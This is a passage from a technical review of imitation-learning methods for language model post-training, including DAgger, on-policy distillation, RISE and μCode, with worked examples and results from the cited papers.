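Online learning can still do better on particular problems. In a two-step example from the paper, the teacher's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake there is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger learns the correction from a handful of runs, while an offline learner has to master the first step. Online learning can also do better when the class has a separate policy for each step, because log|Π| then grows with T and DAgger replaces the factor R with u. This second exception hardly matters for language models, which use the same weights for every token.

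The paper's experiments mostly agree with the theory. Longer runs did not increase the imitator's shortfall for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but the shortfall did grow with length when small transformers had to close nested brackets in the right order. The paper attributes this to longer bracket strings needing a more complex network, which means there is more to learn. The same seems likely to apply to long proofs and large programs, and would make them harder to imitate even if errors don't compound.

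### On-policy distillation

The usual form of online imitation for language models is on-policy distillation. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's probabilities, and Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the motivation for the on-policy kind to DAgger. The student writes a response y to a prompt x. The teacher, often a larger model, reads the same text and reports the probability it would have given each token. Token t then gets the score

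r_t = log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_student(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_<t is the part of the response before that token. Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.30. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is 1.39. This is a policy gradient with the score as the reward, so a response of 500 tokens yields 500 rewards, where an answer checker would yield one.

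DAgger supplies the action the teacher would have taken, but the score here only rates the token the student wrote, which can leave the student without a good alternative. Song and Zheng explain that a negative score pushes that token down and pushes each of the others up in proportion to the probability the student already gives it. Suppose the student gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and the teacher strongly prefers C. When the student writes A and receives a negative score, the update pushes B up 99 times as hard as C. To avoid this, some methods use the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens, or just the few most probable tokens.

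Added up over a response and averaged over the student's own responses, the scores equal minus KL(student ‖ teacher), known as the reverse KL. Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses minimizes KL(teacher ‖ student), the forward KL. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. They part ways when it cannot. Suppose the teacher answers A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the student is so limited that it can only choose between two settings:

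| Student's probabilities for A and B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Forward KL favors the first setting and reverse KL the second. Forward KL averages over the teacher's answers, a tenth of which are B, so it heavily penalizes a student that almost never says B. Reverse KL averages over the student's own answers, so it barely penalizes that student for leaving B out. If A is right, the student trained with reverse KL is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 60% for the student trained with forward KL. If B is right, the student trained with reverse KL is almost never right, even though its teacher was right a tenth of the time.

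The source of the training text and the divergence to minimize are separate choices, since one can compute a forward KL at each token of text the student generated. Comparisons between fine-tuning and on-policy distillation usually change both, which makes it hard to tell which change caused the difference in results.

### When the student cannot match its teacher

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, first tested the case in which the student can match its teacher. They trained a base model with reinforcement learning to produce the teacher, then trained the same base model to imitate it. Teacher and student differ only in their weights, which guarantees that the student can match the teacher. The experiments used models of 1.5 to 3 billion weights on Countdown (a puzzle about combining given integers into a target number),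 grade-school word problems and competition mathematics. On all three tasks, fine-tuning on the teacher's responses reached the teacher's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train.

The result was different with a teacher from outside the model family. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solves over 95% of the grade-school problems, but a student trained offline on its responses scored well below that. The comparison did not include on-policy distillation from the same teacher, so it does not show whether online imitation would have closed the gap.

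Theory confirms that a limited student is a problem, but it does not immediately favor going online. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure how far a student is from its teacher by the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))², summed over whole responses y,

where P and Q are the probabilities the two models give. It is 0 for identical models and 2 for models that never give the same response. Suppose the best student in the class is at a distance of ε². Even with unlimited data, fine-tuning can return a student whose distance is of the order of ε²T, so a best possible distance of 0.001 could become something like 0.5 for responses of 500 tokens. Compounding errors return as soon as the teacher is outside the class.

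Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that adds up a loss token by token can lead to this growth, including the objectives of online imitation. Interaction therefore doesn't solve the problem for a limited student judged by its distance from the teacher. In principle, fixed data contain enough information to avoid the growth. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator gets within a constant factor of the best student's distance, but it requires a search that is impractical for large models. The paper also shows, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor from growing with T, even for a simple class of models.

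Zhang and colleagues reply that distance from the teacher is the wrong thing to measure. They compared a teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528, with an 8-billion-weight student distilled from it, using 840 responses from each to competition problems. The distributions of response length differed by 30% and the frequency of the word "wait" by 29 percentage points, but accuracy differed by only 5.5 points.

Measured by reward, offline imitation has a weakness that is present even when a whole response counts as one decision, so that nothing can compound. Let C be the largest factor by which the best available student's probability for a response exceeds the teacher's. Zhang and colleagues prove that for some problems every offline method falls short of the best student by at least a constant times

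min(1, C log|Π| / n).

A teacher might nearly always solve a problem with a compact argument that its student cannot reproduce. Once in a thousand responses, it writes a longer solution that the student could reproduce. An offline learner needs about a thousand responses to see one it can use. Online, the student writes the longer solution itself, and the teacher only has to score it.

Online imitation helps only if the teacher's scores are useful for ranking what the student can do. In the paper's toy example, a policy is a round cloud of points in the plane, and a point earns a reward of 1 if it lies above the horizontal axis. The teacher's cloud is centered at (−2, 2). One student must keep its center on the vertical axis. The closest it can get to the teacher under reverse KL is (0, 2), which earns about 0.977 on average. Another student's center must have two equal coordinates, so the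 closest it can get is (0, 0), which earns 0.5. Neither student can match the teacher, but only the second has to give up height above the horizontal axis, which determines the reward.

The two cases are hard to tell apart in advance from a teacher's reputation. Zhang and colleagues distilled two 7-billion-weight teachers into the same 1.5-billion-weight student. One raised the student's accuracy on competition problems from 25.0% to 32.8%, the other only to 27.1%. A bound they estimated from saved copies of the student ranked the two teachers correctly, but computing it required the finished training runs and the answer key. Their guarantee for online learning also requires coverage, meaning that the starting model must already give good responses a reasonable probability. Otherwise, the student will never generate the solutions that the teacher could approve.

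### When the teacher makes random errors

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that on-policy distillation helps even when the teacher and student have the same architecture. If these reports are right, a limited student can't be the whole explanation, though they seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The paper attributes the gain to noise in the teacher. At each step the teacher follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise does something else, and the learner must match the good policy after seeing only the noisy one.

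If a noisy step leads to a state that gives no information about the rest of the task, offline imitation can learn the later steps only from runs without noise. The number of runs it needs can then grow like (1 − η)^(−T), where η is the chance of noise at each step and T is the number of steps. At 5% noise, about 0.6% of 100-step runs are noise-free, compared with about one in 140 billion 500-step runs.

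An online student does not have to wait for a clean run, because it acts without the added noise, reaches the later steps itself and asks the teacher there. Each answer may be wrong, but the errors average out over many runs. Sriraman and colleagues analyze an algorithm called NAIL, which keeps a weight for every candidate policy. In each round it runs the weighted mixture, asks the noisy teacher for an action at every step, and increases the weights of the policies that best predicted the answers. When the learner knows the rate and kind of noise, the number of runs it needs grows at most as T². If the noise is unknown, a variant has a guarantee that does not depend on T, provided the good policy is deterministic and the noise is moderate and does not favor any one action too much.

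The experiments support these variants more than they support ordinary on-policy distillation. In one experiment, small models learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. With a clean teacher, most methods worked, and fine-tuning learned fastest. The noisy teacher had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token and wrote only random tokens afterwards. With that teacher, the versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while fine-tuning and ordinary on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million queries to the teacher. The main difference between NAIL and ordinary on-policy distillation is that NAIL has the student always write its most probable token during training instead of sampling. Sampling adds the student's own errors, and this teacher gave no useful guidance after an error.

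The second experiment used mathematics word problems, with a 1-billion-weight teacher and a 270-million-weight student. The experimenters made the teacher noisy by raising its sampling temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random, until its accuracy fell from 59.89% to 0%. Only one version of NAIL learned anything from this noisy teacher. With the clean teacher, all the online methods clearly beat fine-tuning, but this may be because the student, at about a quarter of the teacher's size, had limited capacity. Real teachers are rarely as noisy as the noisy ones in these two experiments. However, the exponential gap sets in once η is well above 1/T, which is an error rate of 0.01% for a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens.

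### What the teacher reveals, and which divergence to use

A student can be trained to minimize reverse KL even on text the teacher generated. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) compares four setups, which vary in whether the student or the teacher generates the text, and in whether the teacher provides its whole distribution at each step or only the probability of the generated token. The paper analyzes how many sampled responses are needed to get close to the best student in the model class, as measured by reverse KL over whole responses. When the teacher provides its whole distribution, the best achievable guarantee is the same whether the student generates the text (online) or the teacher does (offline).

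Offline learning can do better when the teacher reveals only one probability per step. Text written by the teacher shows which tokens the teacher tends to produce. When the student writes the text, a low teacher probability for the student's token doesn't show which of the thousands of other tokens the teacher would have produced, so the number of runs required can grow almost in proportion to the number of alternatives. This is the statistical counterpart of the problem with tokens A, B and C above. It also suggests that on-policy distillation should use the teacher's full distribution where possible.

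Liu, Wei and Zimmert give a second reason for caution. DAgger and on-policy distillation evaluate a candidate policy in situations that earlier policies reached. The paper constructs a two-step problem with a good and a bad policy, in which the bad policy often reaches a situation that the good one handles badly but would rarely reach itself. If training starts from the bad policy, the good one scores worse on the data, and the learner never switches. DAgger's guarantee still holds, but it is of no use here because it is weak when no policy does well on the data. The remedy is to give less weight to situations the candidate would rarely reach.

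These results do not justify ordinary fine-tuning. The offline method with the best guarantee is a new algorithm that also uses the teacher's probabilities, and the constants in the bounds may grow with the length of the response. The guarantees also concern closeness to the teacher, which is a poor guide to accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues' comparison shows.

When a student learns from several teachers, the choice of divergence determines how their predictions are combined. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that minimizing the average forward KL produces the arithmetic mean of the teachers' probabilities, while minimizing the average reverse KL produces their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. If an expert gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.99 and an uninformed teacher gives it 0.5, the arithmetic mean is 0.745 and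 the rescaled geometric mean is 0.91, so reverse KL keeps the student closer to the expert. If the second teacher is misleading instead and gives the right answer 0.0001, the arithmetic mean is 0.495 but the rescaled geometric mean is only 0.09, so under reverse KL one confidently wrong teacher can override the others.

This also applies to training with a single teacher, because a penalty for moving away from the starting model makes that model act as a second teacher. Di and colleagues say this calculation may explain why on-policy distillation tends to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning but sometimes fails badly. They also show that in long responses, reverse KL can steer a student toward a wrong beginning even when it preserves the expert's ranking of complete answers.

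### Software agents over many turns

Agents that fix software bugs violate several premises of offline imitation at once. The student is usually smaller than its teacher, the teacher makes mistakes, and each action changes the files that later actions depend on. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had the student begin each task and a stronger model take over partway through, so the training data included examples of how to continue from situations the student had created. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests, this method achieved relative gains over ordinary imitation of the teacher of 14% for a model with 7 billion weights and 13% for one with 32 billion. If ordinary imitation solved 20% of the tasks, a relative gain of 14% would raise that to 22.8%.

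The DAgger experiment by Li and colleagues also included on-policy distillation, which allows a closer comparison. Every method started from the same two students and used the same software to run the agent. The imitation methods all trained on 2,338 tasks with the same teacher, Qwen3-Coder-30B. Reinforcement learning from test results, on a smaller set of 293 tasks, raised the students' scores only from 11.2% to 11.6% and from 7.7% to 8.2%. On-policy distillation reached 23.4% and 26.2%. DAgger reached 27.3% and 29.8%, which were 3.9 and 3.6 points higher than on-policy distillation.

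On-policy distillation beat fine-tuning by only 0.5 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger. These gains are surprisingly small if the benefit comes from training on situations the student reaches itself, since the student takes every turn in on-policy distillation, while the teacher takes some of them in this version of DAgger. Li and colleagues attribute the small gains to the cold start. An untrained student soon reaches positions from which hardly anything leads to a solution, and the teacher's advice is then spent on those positions. When the teacher takes some of the early turns, more runs make progress. Consistent with this explanation, after 3,000 training samples the smaller model solved 20% of a 100-task subset of SWE-bench with DAgger and 13% with on-policy distillation.

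But the two methods also learn from different signals. DAgger gives the student the full action the teacher would have taken, while the other method gives it only the teacher's ratings of the tokens the student produced. Some of the gap may therefore come from the lack of alternative actions to learn from rather than from the cold start, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The margins are also not large compared with the sampling error of about two points in each score. On 100 further tasks held out from the training collection, DAgger led by one point for the smaller model and three for the larger, which is the same direction but adds little evidence.

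Regardless of these margins, DAgger has the practical advantage of needing only text from the teacher. On-policy distillation usually needs the teacher's token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models as teachers.

### Can the teacher still help on the student's text?

Online imitation needs a teacher that gives good advice on the student's own text, and Cheng and colleagues' results with wrong solutions in the context gave reason to doubt that teachers do. To test this, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin solutions to competition problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. As the student's part got longer, the teacher reached the right answer less often and gave less probability to its top choice of next token. That probability stayed much higher when the teacher continued its own text.

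The training signal weakens when the teacher is less confident. If the teacher gives every candidate token about the same probability, the score log π_teacher − log π_student varies only with the student's own probability and contains no information about which token is better. Liu, Lou and colleagues argue that such a signal reinforces what the student already does. But the formula suggests it would make the student's writing more random, because under a uniform teacher the student's most likely tokens get the lowest scores.

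Allowing very long responses during on-policy distillation modestly hurt the finished student. Its accuracy on the 2024 competition set rose from 42.9% with a 3,000-token limit to 45.8% at 9,000, then fell to 43.3% at 39,000. On the 2026 set, accuracy peaked at 34.2% with a 16,000-token limit and fell to 30.0% at 39,000. Each set has only about thirty problems, so differences of this size could partly be chance, and the evidence for the decline in the teacher's own performance is stronger.

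Their remedy adds a second reward for tokens after which the teacher becomes more confident. It raised the average score over six benchmarks by 1.6 points for the 1.5-billion-weight student and by 2.6 for a 7-billion-weight student. The benefit was greatest where the theory predicts it. On the 2026 problems, the method gained 4.9 points at 39,000 tokens but lost 5.4 at 3,000. But when this reward counted ten times as much as usual, the student learned to write repetitive text, which makes the next token easy to predict and the teacher very confident.

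Another option is to improve the student before the teacher corrects it. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani et al., 2026) examines what happens when a weak student starts on-policy distillation without this preparation. An update that brings the student closer to the teacher at one point in the text also changes its predictions elsewhere, because all predictions share the same weights. For instance, the student may learn to reconsider a step as the teacher does, without being able to complete the new line of reasoning. Its responses then become less coherent, and the teacher's next corrections apply to worse text.

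Offline distillation before the online phase prevented this in their experiments with Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. Offline distillation hardly raised accuracy on new problems by itself, but after enough of it, on-policy distillation produced substantial gains over offline training alone. In a separate comparison, the choice of teacher mattered as much as it had for Zhang and colleagues. Students learned a lot from a teacher of their own size trained with reinforcement learning, but little from a larger teacher with higher benchmark scores.

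## Revising an answer as a multi-step decision problem

Qu and colleagues designed RISE to teach a model to revise its answers. It corrects whole attempts, whereas on-policy distillation corrects a student token by token. To apply DAgger's idea to whole attempts, they first had to turn a single question with a known answer into a task with several steps.

### The decision process

Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward. In RISE, the state is the question together with all earlier attempts and any feedback on them. The action is a complete new attempt, including its reasoning. The next state is the old one followed by the attempt and a fixed request to try again. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Each step is therefore one turn, regardless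 of its length in tokens, and the horizon T is the number of turns, which is five in most of the experiments.

One of the paper's examples is a word problem about ping pong. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20, and the question is how many he scores in total. The first state contains only this problem. In its first attempt, the model calculates the second score as 4 + 4 = 8, answers 12 and gets a reward of 0. The second state contains the problem, the faulty solution, and a message that the answer is incorrect and the model should try again. In its second attempt, the model calculates 4 + 4 × 25% = 5, answers 4 + 5 = 9 and gets a reward of 1.

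The goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards over all turns. With two turns, a model that answers correctly both times scores 2, and one that answers correctly only on the second turn scores 1.

Later papers keep this description but vary the details. *Beyond Binary* (2026) applies it to writing programs, with test results as the feedback, and ends the task once a program passes its tests. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) treats any partly revised solution as a new task from which training can start.

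### How RISE trains a model

1. Fine-tune the base model on multi-turn conversations from a more capable model, so that it learns the format. The runs without a stronger teacher skip this step.
2. Let the current model attempt each training problem, once in the first round and up to twice in the second, stopping as soon as it is right.
3. Obtain a better next attempt. In one variant, a stronger model such as GPT-3.5 reads the conversation and writes five responses, and the answer key picks the best. In the other, the model itself writes 16 alternatives to its failed attempt, and the best of these becomes the example of what to write next.
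4. Train on the resulting conversations, giving more weight to attempts with a higher reward.
5. For the next round, collect new conversations with the trained model, then go back to the base model and train it on the data from all rounds so far.

The weighting in step 4 is called reward-weighted regression, a method that Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal developed for robot control in 2007. It is supervised fine-tuning in which each response y in state s counts in proportion to the exponential of its reward:

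maximize Σ exp(r / τ) log π(y | s).

The temperature τ sets how much the reward matters. A right answer counts 2.72 times as much as a wrong one when τ = 1, and 7.39 times as much when τ = 0.5.

Although this looks like fine-tuning, it is also a form of reinforcement learning. If the responses come from a policy π_old and the model fits the weighted data exactly, the new policy is

π_new(y | s) = π_old(y | s) exp(r / τ) / Z(s),

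where Z(s) is the average of exp(r / τ) over the old policy's responses. This is also the policy that maximizes the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from π_old. Take the earlier example of two answers, each with a probability of 0.5, of which only A earns a reward. With τ = 1, the new probability of A is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.73, exactly where the KL penalty stopped training before.

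One drawback is that Z(s) also determines how much each question counts. A question that the model always gets right counts 2.72 times as much as one it always gets wrong, so training concentrates on what the model can already do. Qu and colleagues therefore subtract from each weight the average weight of all attempts at the same question. With one wrong and one right attempt, the weights 1 and 2.72 become −0.86 and 0.86. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, the weights are zero and the question has no effect. The paper compares this to advantage-weighted regression, but that method subtracts the average from the reward before taking the exponential, so it never gives a negative weight. RISE, as the paper describes it, does give negative weights, which make the wrong attempts less likely.

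In the paper's ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, weighted training did better on later turns than unweighted training. Training on all the conversations also did better than training on only the successful ones.

### Using the trained model with and without a checker

If an answer checker is available during use, the model revises until the checker accepts an answer or the turns run out. Without a checker, the model receives a message after every attempt that its answer is incorrect, even when it is right, and a majority vote over five turns determines the final answer. In one example, the model must work out how many flowers Ryan has if he plants 2 a day for 15 days and 5 do not grow. It answers 25, 25, 35, 25 and 25, so the vote returns the correct answer, 25. With or without a checker, the model sees only its most recent attempts, up to the number of training rounds,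 because it never trained on longer histories.

Accuracy without a checker therefore reflects both revising and voting. Voting helps by itself, so the fair comparison is with the same vote over five independent first attempts.

### Results on grade-school mathematics

These results date from 2024 and come from models that were small even then, so they are useful mainly for comparing methods. All figures are percentages of GSM8K problems solved.

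| Model and training | First attempt | Five parallel attempts, vote | Five turns, vote | Five turns, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, initial fine-tuning only | 32.9 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 55.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, one round with a stronger teacher | 35.6 | 49.7 | 50.7 | 63.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, two rounds with a stronger teacher | 37.3 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 68.4 |
| Mistral 7B, one round with a stronger teacher | 35.3 | 50.6 | 59.2 | 68.6 |
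| Mistral 7B, one round on its own attempts | 36.8 | 44.4 | 39.5 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, one round on its own attempts | 65.6 | 80.7 | 73.8 | 81.2 |

Before RISE's own rounds of training, Llama 2 did worse with five turns than with five parallel attempts. After two rounds, it did better with turns by 4 points. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so Llama 2's lead is fairly good evidence that turns work better after training, and Mistral's lead of 8.6 points is stronger evidence. On MATH, which has harder competition problems, Llama 2 scored 10.4% with either five turns or five parallel attempts, while Mistral scored 18.4% with turns and 9.5% in parallel. The published version of the paper also compares seven to ten turns with the same number of parallel attempts on GSM8K. There was almost no difference after one round of training, and turns led by 1.3 to 3.1 points after two.

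Without a stronger teacher, however, Llama 3 mostly learned to answer better the first time. Training on its own attempts raised its first-attempt accuracy from 45.3% to 65.6%, but the gain from using five turns grew only from 7.2 to 8.2 points. Qu and colleagues expect more rounds of training to help, since the model first has to learn to match the best of its own 16 samples, but they lacked the computing power to test this. The SCoRe paper later criticized the dependence on a stronger teacher.

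For Mistral 7B trained on its own attempts, the paper reports a gain of 6.6 points over five turns, but the accuracies it lists, 36.8% on the first attempt and 39.5% after five turns, differ by only 2.7. The published version has the same discrepancy. A first-attempt accuracy of about 32.9% would explain the 6.6-point gain and, almost exactly, the gain reported with a checker, so the 36.8% may be the error. Whichever figure is wrong, five turns did worse than five parallel attempts.

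Qu and colleagues suggest that a model can fix an error it has just made because earlier attempts give it room for computation that it cannot do in a single answer. In support, they found that correct answers were more probable after the attempts in RISE's data than directly after the question. They expect no such benefit for questions of fact, where the model lacks the knowledge.

### Attempts in sequence or in parallel

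Making five attempts in sequence takes more compute and time than making five in parallel, because each later attempt has to process the earlier ones and cannot start until they finish.

With a perfect checker, it is easy to state when a sequence is better. Parallel attempts follow the best-of-N formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k for k attempts that each succeed with probability p. In a sequence, let q_m be the chance that attempt m succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. The chance of at least one success is then

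1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_k).

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, at least one of five parallel attempts succeeds 67% of the time. If the attempts are made in sequence and seeing a failed attempt raises the chance of success on each later one to 0.3, at least one succeeds 81% of the time. If it instead lowers the chance to 0.1, because the model tends to repeat itself, this falls to 48%.

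Reasoning models without special training seem to be in the last position. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared parallel attempts with sequential ones, in which the model sees its earlier solutions. They used competition mathematics and programming problems, with Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 distilled models and Gemini 2.5. Parallel attempts did better for the same number of solutions, and the researchers tested three explanations. The first was that parallel attempts get a vote or a selection at the end, but adding the same step to sequential attempts narrowed the gap without closing it. The second was that sequential attempts have longer inputs, but adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did not reduce Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy. The third, a lack of exploration, had the most support. When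 the models could see earlier solutions, they reasoned much less and wrote solutions that were more alike. On one problem, Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer, 147, in its seventh and eighth attempts, with nearly the same argument.

*The Sequential Edge* (2025) found the opposite on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher with sequential attempts than with parallel ones at every budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The two results may be compatible, because this comparison held the number of tokens equal, not the number of solutions. Dividing a few thousand tokens among parallel attempts leaves few for the reasoning in each.

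RISE's results suggest that training can change which approach is better. But even its trained models gained less from each further attempt. With a checker, Llama 2's second attempt solved about 25% of the problems that the first had missed. The third solved 15% of those remaining, and the fourth and fifth 11% each. Much of this decline is expected, because the remaining problems are harder.

Sequences of attempts can also help improve the first attempt. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decision process for online reinforcement learning, in which the model retries only after a failure. It aims to minimize the expected number of failures before a success. If every attempt succeeds with probability q, this number is (1 − q)/q, or 9 for q = 0.1 and 4 for q = 0.2.

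When a conversation includes several attempts at a problem, it is unclear which attempts to credit for an eventual success. To simplify the problem, Dao and colleagues assume that a failed attempt affects later ones only by having failed, and that the expected number of further attempts is the same after every failure. They prove that, under these assumptions, it is enough to credit each attempt with its own reward, so training makes a successful retry more likely without crediting the failure before it. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights reached 13.7% first-attempt accuracy with this method, compared with 11.5% with standard reinforcement learning. With a smaller model, the method also beat standard training that used twice as many attempts per problem, and it matched that training's best accuracy with 39% fewer tokens.

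### Do DAgger's premises hold for RISE?

RISE broadly follows DAgger. The model acts, a teacher supplies better actions in the states the model reached, and each round trains on all the data collected so far. However, Qu and colleagues give no convergence theorem for RISE, and DAgger's assumptions hold only partly for RISE.

The clearest problem is that DAgger needs a teacher that can give good advice wherever the learner ends up. GPT-3.5 solved only 66.4% of GSM8K problems on its first attempt, so sometimes all five of its responses will be wrong. When the model is its own teacher, it gets the least help on the questions where it most needs it. The chance that 16 samples include a right answer is 97% if each succeeds with probability 0.2, but only 15% if each succeeds with probability 0.01. A model that teaches itself also changes from round to round, whereas DAgger's proof assumes a fixed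 teacher.

The model also has to be able to imitate its teacher. Both kinds of teacher select a response using the answer key, which the model does not have. The question determines the answer in principle, but a small model often cannot work it out, so even the best policy it could learn is likely to disagree with the teacher often.

Another premise is that training covers the states the model reaches in use. RISE collects states from the current model but stops each conversation at the first right answer, so the training data contain no examples of what to do after one. Without a checker, the model often has to continue after a right answer. After one round of training, Llama 2 changed 12.3% of its right answers to wrong ones between the first and second turns, and 3.9% between the last two. DAgger would have had the teacher label these states too. Qu and colleagues tried adding them in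 two ways. Repeating the right answer in the data lowered five-turn accuracy from 50.7% to 46.2%, perhaps because the model learned spurious patterns from the duplicates. Following it with a different right solution gave 51.1%, about the same as without the added data.

The recoverability premise fits best. A wrong attempt can lose at most the reward for its own turn, because a capable teacher who takes over can write a correct solution whatever the earlier attempts were. Therefore, u is at most 1.

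The condition on regret is harder to defend, because RISE trains a neural network, whose loss is not convex in its weights. The guarantee also requires on the order of uT rounds, which is about five here, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Qu and colleagues ran two rounds with the stronger teacher and one without it, too few to tell whether accuracy was approaching a limit or what that limit would be.

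### Is the benefit due to the horizon?

DAgger's main theoretical advantage is that its bound grows with the number of steps T, while the bound for copying the teacher grows with T². That is a factor of 500 over 500 tokens but only a factor of five over five turns. Both bounds are also too loose to be useful at RISE's error rates. If the model disagrees with the teacher half the time, the bound for copying allows a loss of 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 over five turns, although the total reward cannot exceed 5. DAgger's bound allows a loss of 2.5. Neither bound seems able to explain an improvement of a few points.

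More plausibly, the model needs to see mistakes like its own, followed by corrections. Qu and colleagues tested parts of this explanation. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on the correct teacher responses from RISE's data, but placed each directly after the question, the model reached only 34.0% over five turns. Placing the teacher responses after failed attempts worked better. Collecting the failed attempts from the model itself also worked better than using only a stronger model's data.

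A model can also learn from another model's mistakes. Mistral 7B reached 62.7% over five turns when it trained on conversations collected from Llama 2, compared with 59.2% when it trained on its own. Llama 2 reached 45.2% with Mistral's mistakes and 50.7% with its own. It scored lower with Mistral's because its first attempts were worse, but it improved more over the five turns, by 18.1 points compared with 15.1.

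The evidence therefore supports training on failed attempts that the model can understand more strongly than it supports collecting those attempts from the model itself. These single comparisons between two 7-billion-parameter models are not enough to determine how similar the mistakes need to be.

### μCode and one-step recoverability

Readers have to infer recoverability for RISE from its decision process. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) argue for recoverability explicitly and base a training method, μCode, on it. The model has up to three turns to write a program that passes a set of tests, and it sees the results of the public tests after each attempt. Additional private tests determine whether the final program is correct.

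The paper's argument uses the advantage A*(s, a), which is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally, minus the expected total reward from acting optimally throughout. Whether a program is correct depends only on the problem and the program, so an optimal policy can write a correct one in the next turn, however bad the last one was. A bad program therefore lowers the expected total reward by at most 1. This gives −1 ≤ A* ≤ 0, the condition the proof needs, which corresponds to u = 1 in DAgger's bound. The paper states the condition as A* ≤ 1, but that is true of any task, since no action can beat the optimal one.

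Each round of μCode has four steps:

1. Run the current program writer, called the generator, on the training problems and add its attempts to all the earlier data.
2. Train a second model, the verifier, to score a program from the problem and the program alone, using the true test results as labels.
3. For each problem, find the program with the highest score among all those collected so far.
4. Fine-tune the generator to write that program in every state recorded for the problem.

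The teacher is a search through the generator's past attempts. It recommends the same program after every failure, so the generator could in theory learn to ignore the test results. In use, the generator writes five candidates per turn. The public tests and the verifier select one, and the generator sees that candidate's test results in the next turn.

The theorem for μCode is essentially DAgger's bound with u = 1. Some policy in the sequence falls short of the teacher by at most the order of T(ε + γ_N), where ε is the error of the best policy in the class and γ_N is the average regret. The theorem's assumptions have some of the same weaknesses as those in RISE. The proof assumes a fixed, optimal teacher, but μCode's teacher changes whenever the verifier does and can choose only from programs the generator has already written. The experiments ran for only two rounds, and with three turns,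 T and T² differ by only a factor of three.

The results are mixed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python tasks, first with one candidate per turn and then with five. The middle row is Multi-STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own successful conversations.

| Training | Llama 1B, MBPP | Llama 1B, HumanEval | Llama 8B, MBPP | Llama 8B, HumanEval |
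|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 / 48.5 | 29.3 / 34.3 | 58.9 / 68.1 | 60.4 / 61.2 |
| Multi-STaR | 36.7 / 47.9 | 33.5 / 39.6 | 57.7 / 68.6 | 59.8 / 63.2 |
| μCode | 37.9 / 50.7 | 35.4 / 41.7 | 62.3 / 68.8 | 57.9 / 62.2 |

With five candidates, μCode clearly beats Multi-STaR only for the smaller model, and by just 2 to 3 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its scores have a sampling error of nearly 4 points. Most of the benefit of five candidates comes from running the public tests. For the smaller model on MBPP, choosing a candidate at random gives 37.9%, the verifier alone 45.1%, the public tests alone 49.8%, and both together 50.7%. The verifier was more useful in training, where the programs it chose made better examples on MBPP than programs chosen for passing all the tests. Jain and colleagues note that they trained on only 374 problems, used only Python, and tested no model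 with more than 8 billion parameters.

### What recoverability leaves out

The argument for one-step recoverability works whenever the reward depends only on the question and the latest attempt, so it applies to RISE's mathematics problems as well as to programming. It does not work for an agent whose earlier actions have permanent effects, such as deleting files. It also describes what an optimal policy could do, which a real model may be unable to match.

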